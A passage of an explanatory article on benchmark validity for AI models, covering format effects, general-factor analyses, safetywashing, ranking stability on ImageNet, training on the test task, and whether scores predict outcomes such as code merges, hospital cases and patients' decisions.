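Desai and colleagues tested how format affects benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key exactly, and free answers graded by a language model. They used a regression to estimate how much a shared format and a shared label each added to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they grouped the formats into two, model-graded and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for label fell to about zero.

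This is weaker evidence about format than it seems, because every model-graded benchmark in the comparison tests refusal and only one refusal benchmark uses another format. The second regression therefore mostly compares refusal tests with capability tests, and would give format a large coefficient even if the difference came from what the benchmarks measure. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, does support the format explanation, because it ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal tests.

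A second comparison, of race and gender bias, is closer to what Campbell and Fiske recommended. Several benchmarks give separate scores for the two. If they measured gender bias well, one benchmark's gender score should agree more with another's gender score than with its own race score. But correlations between scores from the same benchmark for different groups were, on average, 0.72 higher than correlations between scores from different benchmarks for the same group. Some of this gap may come from different definitions of bias, since the benchmarks differ in their tasks and scoring rules as well as their formats, but a "gender bias" score still depends heavily on which benchmark produced it.

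### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that it can't be determined from the text. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have reasoned badly about what the text implies.

To see which explanation fits better, Desai and colleagues compared BBQ accuracy's correlations with reasoning benchmarks to its correlations with other bias benchmarks. The correlations with reasoning benchmarks were stronger by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Of the 11 recent model releases they also checked, three reported BBQ accuracy, and two of those reported no other bias test.

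Scores on another bias test, from the DecodingTrust collection, were more closely linked to knowledge than to bias in the same calculation. In this test, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as education, race and gender, and lose marks if their predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may therefore score worse.

Bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that a reasoning test can correlate more strongly with BBQ than they do, even if its correlation isn't very high. The comparison shows that BBQ accuracy is poor evidence of whatever the other bias tests measure, but it can't show that any of them measures bias well.

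Eight of the study's nine main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for newer ones. The ninth, for OR-Bench, pointed the same way in both groups but was no longer statistically significant. All nine held when the researchers replaced their default grading model on the four benchmarks where they could compare two graders.

### One general factor, and two ways to read it

Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks may be hard to tell apart because a model that does well on one capability benchmark usually does well on the others. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extreme possibilities. Many leaderboards implicitly assume the first, that every benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the rest. In the second, a single general ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common:

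score of model i on item j = λ_j × g_i + error

Here g_i is the model's general ability, and the item's loading, λ_j, is how strongly success on the item depends on that ability. Psychologists call g a general factor, and Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904.

Published results are closer to the second possibility. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 90% of the variance. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

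These percentages depend on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the principal component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five unrelated benchmarks, the share would be 20%. A share of 90% requires an average correlation of roughly 0.875.

The factor may reflect a real general capability. A model that follows instructions well, keeps track of context and reasons accurately should do better on almost any test. Alternatively, the factor may reflect causes that improve many separate capabilities at once. Larger models trained on more and better text may learn more facts and also become better at arithmetic, even if no single ability is responsible for both.

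Children's height and vocabulary illustrate the second reading. Among pupils aged 5 to 15, taller ones tend to know more words because they are older. A statistical analysis could combine height and vocabulary into one "general growth" factor, but measuring a child's height still wouldn't measure their vocabulary. Similarly, the overlap between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks doesn't prove they measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for a general factor, and suggest removing it before comparing the benchmarks again.

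The variation left after removing the first component need not match the benchmarks' labels. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the second component accounted for 7% of the variance and put two mathematics benchmarks on opposite sides, grouping GSM8K's school problems with a programming test and MATH's harder problems with a test of graduate-level science. This split may reflect difficulty more than subject, but 19 models are too few to tell.

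### Taking model size into account

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns investigated whether the general factor mainly reflects model size. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a factor that explained 65.6% of the variance in scores across 591 models and named it "artificial general ability". Size explained only about a quarter of the variation in that factor.

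Kearns used results for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes spotting sarcasm, following logical arguments and tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then compared two existing methods with a new one that combined them.

The first method was ordinary factor analysis, which researchers use to find hidden traits behind human test results:

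B = LF + E

B contains every model's score on every task, F contains the models' levels on a few hidden capabilities, and L shows how much each task depends on each capability. E contains errors specific to a task, such as confusing instructions. This method does not use model size.

The second method builds on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size or the amount of computation used to train it. Ruan and colleagues replaced size with the top principal components of the benchmark scores, then used those to predict results on other tasks. Their method does not model task-specific error separately, so a quirk of one benchmark can become part of an estimated "capability".

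The structured capabilities model, as Kearns calls the new method, keeps the error term and makes each capability depend partly on size:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a language model, and w is how strongly their number affects the capability. Kearns also expected scores to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly from the level of random guessing, then faster, then slowly again near 100%. To allow for this, the method first transforms each score:

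transformed score = log((score − guessing rate) / (1 − score))

This is the basic form, leaving out two constants that adjust for each task.

Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest in simple tasks such as counting objects, the second in tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third in tracking changes over several steps. Kearns concluded that including model size showed that the general factor was illusory.

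The results don't support that explanation. When Kearns transformed the scores but left out model size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as when size was included, so the transformation had broken up the dominant factor. Separately, removing the part of each score that size could predict lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula above, the principal component's share would fall only from about 66% to 51%. Size alone can't explain the correlation that remains, but shared causes that parameter count leaves out, such as the amount and quality of training data, could still explain much of it.

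Other comparisons were also mixed. Adding size improved two standard measures that balance accuracy against complexity, but slightly worsened the absolute fit. Kearns also left out each task in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the highest fifth of scores on the missing task.

| Method | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
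| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the gap in the averages came from one task. Both methods did much better than size alone, which is good evidence that patterns across benchmarks contain information that size doesn't. But all 19 tasks were multiple choice, so the study couldn't separate capabilities from the effects of that format.

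### Safety scores that follow general capability

If most capability scores rise together, a safety score may rise with them without showing any separate progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. They used the principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as a general capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmarks correlated with it. In the chat models that produced their main results, this component captured 70.8% of the variance.

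Some researchers used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as tests of alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.787 with general capability, and Chatbot Arena had one of 0.621. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the two alignment tests resembled ordinary capability tests. MT-Bench scores also had a correlation of 0.798 with the amount of computation used in training.

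Ren and colleagues recommend that makers of safety benchmarks report how strongly their scores correlate with capability scores. A high correlation means that the benchmark adds little evidence of safety beyond the capability score. It doesn't mean that the models are unsafe, because greater capability can prevent some accidents. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random numbers would also have one. Desai and colleagues found a weaker tendency in a broader set of tests. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark, by an average of 0.04.

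A single benchmark can also mix safety and capability items. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), looks for this with a version of item response theory that allows each answer to depend on several abilities. It analysed 100 openly available models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without using information about what each benchmark tested, it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety.

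Most benchmarks matched their labels. Six that test how models respond to harmful requests had absolute correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with the safety dimension, whose sign is arbitrary. BBQ was a clear exception. Its correlation was 0.85 with general reasoning and almost zero with safety. This is stronger evidence than Desai and colleagues' comparison because it doesn't depend on how well other bias tests agree.

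WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. Ai2 scored it so that failing to supply the knowledge counted as safe, which made weaker models look safer. A model that lacks the knowledge can get the same score as one that refuses to answer. When Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 1,000 WMDP questions, it refused 666.

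Other benchmarks mixed items that tracked different dimensions. In HarmBench, scores on requests for help with crimes such as phishing tracked the safety dimension, but scores on requests for copyrighted song lyrics tracked it much less. In WildJailbreak, scores on harmful requests tracked safety, while scores on harmless requests, which test for over-refusal, tended to track reasoning. Averaging the two kinds of item can hide a model's weakness on one of them.

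The two dimensions reappeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis, but a different set of benchmarks might produce others, and the analysis included no models released after March 2025. The six safety benchmarks agreed strongly, whereas Desai and colleagues found weak agreement among many refusal tests. Ai2's six mostly present a harmful request and check whether the model complies, and this shared method could explain some of their agreement. Adding a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks would help to show how much.

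## Can a benchmark with a misleading score still rank models correctly?

Readers of a leaderboard often only want to know which model is better. A benchmark can show them that even if every score on it is wrong, provided the errors are similar for every model. Let c be a model's true success rate on new problems and s the stable error in its score. The gap between models A and B is then

score of A − score of B = (c_A − c_B) + (s_A − s_B)

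If the errors are equal, the second bracket is zero and the gap is correct. If they differ, A still ranks above a weaker model B unless B's extra error is larger than A's real lead.

Suppose three models take a mathematics benchmark whose answers have leaked.

| Model | Success on new problems | Score if the leak adds 10 points to each | Score if the leak adds 0, 8 and 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
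| A | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| B | 74% | 84% | 82% |
| C | 68% | 78% | 83% |

A benchmark with misleading scores can still rank models correctly, depending on how much its errors vary from model to model. If it inflates every model's score by the same amount, the order is right. Unequal errors can reverse the order, and rerunning the test would give the same reversed order.

### Hardt's case for rankings

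Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks mainly as a way to rank models. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes critics' claims that benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming and give "a skewed picture of model capabilities". In an essay for the institute, he accepts all of these criticisms and asks why benchmarks have still driven so much progress.

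Statistical theory gave researchers little reason to expect that a benchmark with a misleading score would still rank models correctly. Repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score on the same test may fit it to quirks of that test, so textbooks advised keeping the test items secret. Researchers instead published them and competed on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for nearly a decade. Hardt calls benchmarks a mistake but credits them with making machine learning what it is.

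His explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another, while scores don't. He concludes that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". A developer may learn little about a model's accuracy elsewhere from its 83% accuracy on ImageNet, but the better of two models on ImageNet will probably also be better on other image tests.

### A second ImageNet test

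Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's test images. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to check them following instructions based on the original ones. They then ran more than 60 existing models on 10,000 of the new images. The table shows five of those models.

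| Model | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on new test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, which wiped out roughly five years of progress, but the order hardly changed except among near-equal models. A straight line describes the results well:

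new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the original test would get about 69% on the new one, and a model that scored 60% would get about 46%. The better model's lead would grow slightly, from 20 points to about 22.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than the older models did. If developers had been fitting their models to the original test images, the newest should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of adjustment. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just harder. They couldn't rule out overfitting that had inflated every model's score equally, but that wouldn't affect the ranking.

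The difficulty of the new test depended on how Recht and colleagues chose its images. Workers had looked at grids of photographs and selected those that showed a named object. With images that workers had selected about as often as the original test images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. With the images that workers had selected most often, it was 2.1 points higher. Both sets came from the same source and had correct labels, yet the 14-point difference between them was about as large as the gap between the worst and best of nearly all the post-AlexNet neural networks they tested. A claim that a model has reached human-level accuracy can therefore depend on how the test images were chosen.

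### A dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible

The remade test still used ImageNet's categories and photo source, and all the models had learned from the same ImageNet training images. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) removed these similarities by using 1,000 categories unrelated to ImageNet's, with 1,000 images for each from a huge crawl of the web. A program assigned images to categories by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the results, so many labels were wrong.

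Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine neural network designs from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). They knew which order to expect, so they gave every design the same tuning budget to avoid adjusting one until it ranked as expected. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, but the designs ranked in the same order on both. Their improvements relative to AlexNet had a correlation of 0.99 across the two datasets. On both, the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet.

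Wrong labels needn't change a ranking if they affect every model in the same way. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong at random and no model's answer ever matches a wrong label. Each model then keeps 80% of its true score, so a score of 80% becomes 64% and a score of 70% becomes 56%. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that, when labellers are unreliable, collecting only one label per item is best for comparing models. The order can change when the mistakes favour particular models, as faulty coding tests can favour models that remember the official fix.

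These results are about image classifiers, and Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending them to the use of scores as measures of capability. Nine designs from a single decade are also easier to rank than rival products released in the same month. When the researchers trained the designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. Agents with neighbouring ranks on SWE-bench Verified were similarly hard to tell apart.

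ImageNet's ranking became less trustworthy near the top. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' accuracy under the original labels with their accuracy under a corrected set. The two accuracies rose together among the less accurate half of the models but were less closely related among the better ones. Several models agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. When models make fewer mistakes than the original labels contain, one of them can rank first by reproducing those labels' mistakes.

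### Practice without the test items

Hardt doesn't assume that his defence carries over to language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. Developers in the ImageNet era trained their models on the same images, but language models are trained on different and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so their scores may contain very different errors.

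Leaked test items can make a benchmark rank models wrongly, and so can practice on the same kind of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls such practice "training on the test task". A pupil who has worked through dozens of old exam papers will usually beat an equally able one who has never seen the format, even if neither has seen this year's questions. Developers can give a model this advantage by adding questions and answers to its training data, or by choosing the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models unfair.

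They tested 56 base models on MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's school mathematics. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report such practices. Newer models may also have used more computation, so the researchers allowed for this with a formula:

accuracy = guessing rate + α × max(0, log(compute) − threshold) + θ × N

Here α is how quickly accuracy rises with computation once a model does better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

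The researchers then fine-tuned every model, giving each a short round of extra training on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. In a second experiment, they tried to create a similar lead by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models.

| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
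|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A third experiment suggests that memorised answers weren't the main cause. On ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues), a model's answer is usually taken to be the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant lead when tested this way, but they had a large one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same items with lettered options, as MMLU does. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, while practice with multiple choice would help mainly with lettered options.

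The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model can learn both mathematics and the test format from 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models may have learned useful skills from similar material, and the older models may then have learned those skills from the extra training. In that case, the newer models' original lead reflected a real difference in skill between the models as released.

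### Giving every model the same practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether equal practice also makes benchmarks agree on how models rank. For each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each of 61 models on the training questions, then tested it on the test questions. The table shows the average Kendall's tau between benchmarks' rankings, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order.

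| Benchmarks compared | As released | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Question answering | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Medicine | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Without ties, two benchmarks rank a share (1 − tau)/2 of model pairs in opposite orders. On average, this share fell from 24% to 12%. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, it fell from more than a fifth to 8%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

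The practice could have created this agreement, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the same order in the models before fine-tuning. They measured how well each model predicted text published in 2025, after the models' release. Among base models, the average tau between this ranking and the benchmark rankings after practice was 0.78, which is good evidence that equal practice revealed an existing order. The average was only 0.51 among models trained to follow instructions, since such training tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

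The overall improvement may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had produced odd results, such as no improvement for more than a fifth of the models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the study didn't include the leading commercial models. Some companies make it difficult for outsiders to fine-tune their models, and many benchmarks no longer come with training questions.

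Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, introduced a version in March 2026 that needs no training set. It has two stages:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. The model answers the benchmark's own questions many times each. The method treats the most common answer to each question as correct and rewards the model for giving it.

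The second stage doesn't use the answer key. The rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. When Wang and Heckel had models practise on only half the questions of MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the models did almost as well on the other half, which suggests that the improvement didn't depend on practising on the same questions used in the test.

They also compared base models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. One Llama-based model scored 0.6% on MATH500 before the practice and 40.5% afterwards. Its fine-tuned version went from 50.0% to 46.3%, so the gap between them shrank from 49 points to 6. The scores before practice came from earlier papers, and differences in set-up may explain part of the change. However, versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent advantage,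 which suggests that their training had added more than familiarity.

For one small model on GSM8K, the new method took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a training set. But rewarding the most common answer can fail. On a test of diagnosing patients from their records, a model that skipped the first stage ended up answering "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. The method also doesn't suit programming tasks, where two correct programs can look quite different, so agreement between answers is a poor guide to correctness.

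### Combining several rankings

Even when models have had equal practice, there is still the question of how to combine many tasks into one leaderboard. Hardt compares this to an election, in which adding weak candidates can change the winner. Suppose a leaderboard averages two models' ranks on three tasks. Model A wins the first two and model B wins the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67.

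Two weaker models then join, taking the last two places on the first two tasks but finishing between B and A on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's average is still 1.67. B takes the lead even though neither model's answers have changed. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this reversal, but the tasks with the widest spread of scores would then have the most influence.

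### The right order for the wrong trait

Benchmarks can rank models the same way without measuring the abilities they are named for. After the models had equal practice, agreement was 0.80 among the medicine benchmarks and 0.81 between the medicine and question-answering benchmarks. A single component accounted for 86% of the variance in all the scores, up from 70%, and models trained with more computation tended to score higher on it. The rankings are therefore good evidence of which models are stronger overall, much like the general factor in other studies, but they give little reason to think that the top model on a medical test is especially strong in medicine.

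Equal practice also changes what the ranking measures. Zhang and colleagues say that the ranking then compares models' potential, and that testing models as released is still the way to judge whether they are ready to use. Potential matters to a company that will train a model further on its own documents, but not to someone choosing a chatbot to use as it is. The method would be especially unsuitable for tests of a model's tendencies. If testers trained every model to refuse dangerous requests before measuring how often it refused them, they would remove the differences they wanted to find.

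### Decisions that need a level

A correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. Suppose a company will use only a model that solves at least 82% of new problems. None of the three models in the opening example qualifies. If the leak adds ten points to each score, the ranking is still correct, but A and B both appear to qualify, and the company wrongly adopts one of them.

Preparation can change a model's score substantially. On Wang and Heckel's diagnosis test, MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored 69.4% as released and 86% after their two stages of practice. A hospital planning to install the released version would need to judge it by the lower score.

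Scores that are too low can be just as misleading. Suppose an AI company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and an unfamiliar format lowers every model's score by 15 points. The test would still rank the models correctly, but a model whose true level was 70% would score 55% and would not get the extra safeguards.

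## Do benchmark scores predict performance outside the test?

A company can judge whether a model's score is high enough only if it knows what the score means for the work the model will do. To find out, researchers test the benchmark's criterion validity. They choose an outcome that matters, measure it without the benchmark, and check how well the scores predict it. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a depression questionnaire. Psychologists have compared its scores with clinical diagnoses, and the answers to one of its questions with later suicide attempts. Benchmark makers rarely run such checks, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026).

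Researchers often have outcomes for only a few models, so they can't estimate precisely how well scores predict those outcomes. If scores and outcomes correlate at 0.6 across seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.93. With 100 models, it would run from 0.46 to 0.71. These intervals are valid only if the models are independent, and several versions from one developer are not.

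Random error in the outcome also lowers the correlation, as the square-root limit implies. Researchers can estimate what the correlation would be if neither measure contained random error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of scores × reliability of outcome)

If the two reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.40, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.30/0.60, or 0.50. The correction deals only with random error, so it doesn't help if the outcome is biased.

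A third difficulty is that most benchmarks test a model alone. In ordinary use, a person decides what to tell the model and whether to follow its advice, so the result depends on both the person and the model.

### Would a project accept the code?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared scores on SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a project. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's software tests, which also have faults.

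Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the models' benchmark scores. The 68% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points because it is based on only 47 patches, and METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out. With it included, the gap could be roughly 17 to 30 points.

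The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. These faults varied by model, so the scores also didn't reflect some of the models' differences. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but maintainers approved hardly any more of Opus 4's patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, but its code quality was better.

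METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. Newer models may also do better. METR found some evidence that approval rates were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 points a year. But the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best at their release.

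The gap between models and people is smaller in records of real decisions. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that projects accepted 57% of the changes AI agents proposed to make software more efficient, compared with 65% of those proposed by people. However, programmers may have discarded the agents' worst work before submitting it. Half of the accepted agent changes were accepted within about two minutes, so many of them probably went in without a careful review of their quality.

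### Medical exams and hospital records

MedQA, a popular medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. Alaa and colleagues tested it against records from a large academic hospital. They matched each question with ten notes in which the doctor's assessment and plan included the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis. They tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on the questions and the hospital cases. The last column of the table covers only the cases matched to questions that the model answered correctly.

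| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Cases matched to correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Llama 3 did best on the hospital cases despite scoring 17 points lower than GPT-4 on MedQA. Across the seven models, the correlation between MedQA and hospital-case scores is about −0.06. This is weak evidence that MedQA can't rank models, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.73. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the hospital cases, which may explain its low score there.

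The last column is better evidence because it compares each model with itself. If a correct exam answer showed that a model could use the same knowledge in practice, its accuracy on the matching cases should be close to 100%. Instead, it was only 1 to 14 percentage points higher than its accuracy on all the cases. Part of the difficulty is that the exam lists possible answers and the hospital cases don't. Two cases with the same diagnosis can also differ in many ways, so Alaa and colleagues suggest that doctors help define which cases are similar enough to compare. They also propose that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, which would keep patients' data private.

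### When patients use the model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when people without medical training consult a model. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and gave them invented medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 responses.

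| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

Most of the control group used search engines or trusted websites, and the group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. All four groups were about equally accurate in choosing what to do, and most of their choices were wrong.

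In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions participants picked from them were correct only slightly more often. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care for one and to lie down in a dark room for the other.

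Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to participants' success in each scenario, and some scores above 80% corresponded to success rates below 20%. This gap is more convincing evidence than the lack of correlation, because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had only six, so a score of 60% would have a standard error of 20 points.

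A language model playing the patient was not a good substitute for the human participants. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than they did, and its success in a scenario didn't predict theirs. Today's models are much stronger than the three in this study and may be better at asking for missing details. But those three could already handle most of the scenarios alone, so a higher exam score wouldn't by itself show that people could now use a model safely.

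### Teaching knowledge and pupils' progress

In education, researchers can compare a model's judgements with expert opinion and with what pupils later learn. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) gave 16 language models transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools. The models rated seven aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. Trained experts had already rated videos of the same lessons. Hardy and Kim also had a value-added measure for each teacher, which estimates how much more or less pupils learned in a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

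The study compared lessons in pairs to check whether the lesson a model rated higher was also the one experts rated higher, or the one whose teacher's pupils had learned more. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Models that agreed more with the experts were no better at identifying the teachers whose pupils learned most, and many models tended to give higher ratings to lessons by teachers whose pupils had learned less.

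Hardy and Kim then combined the models' ratings, giving more weight to models that had done well on benchmarks of teaching knowledge. This often made the ratings match pupils' progress less closely, and so did counting only the lessons on which three models agreed. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error. A school is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by switching to a model with a higher score.

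The outcome is very noisy. A value-added measure covers a teacher's whole year, while the models rated part of a lesson without any view of the classroom. Noise would normally pull the correlations towards zero without making them negative. But the models shared so many errors that they don't count as 16 independent results. The study is good evidence against using these ratings to judge teachers, but it can't show how well a model would teach.

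### Scores that do track people's judgements or useful work

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, found a much closer match between benchmarks and human opinion. They tested four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, released in 2023, on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks. More than 2,000 people compared the models' responses with those of GPT-3.5 in over 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences. The researchers then used the relation between benchmark scores and human ratings in three of the models to predict the fourth model's ratings from its benchmark scores, and the predictions were usually close.

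Most benchmark scores, however, had little relation to ratings of help with language, and ratings for safety and for resisting harmful or dishonest requests tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. With only four models, two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in 24. The models also differed mainly in size, so any two measures that improved with size would correlate. The study supports using benchmarks to tell a much better chatbot from a much worse one, but telling apart rival models of similar quality would be a harder test.

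Better models can also save people time. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or without AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and analysing an experiment. Each additional year of model progress cut the time people needed by about 8%. Merali used release dates instead of benchmark scores. Newer models tend to score higher, so the result supports benchmarks, but only indirectly.

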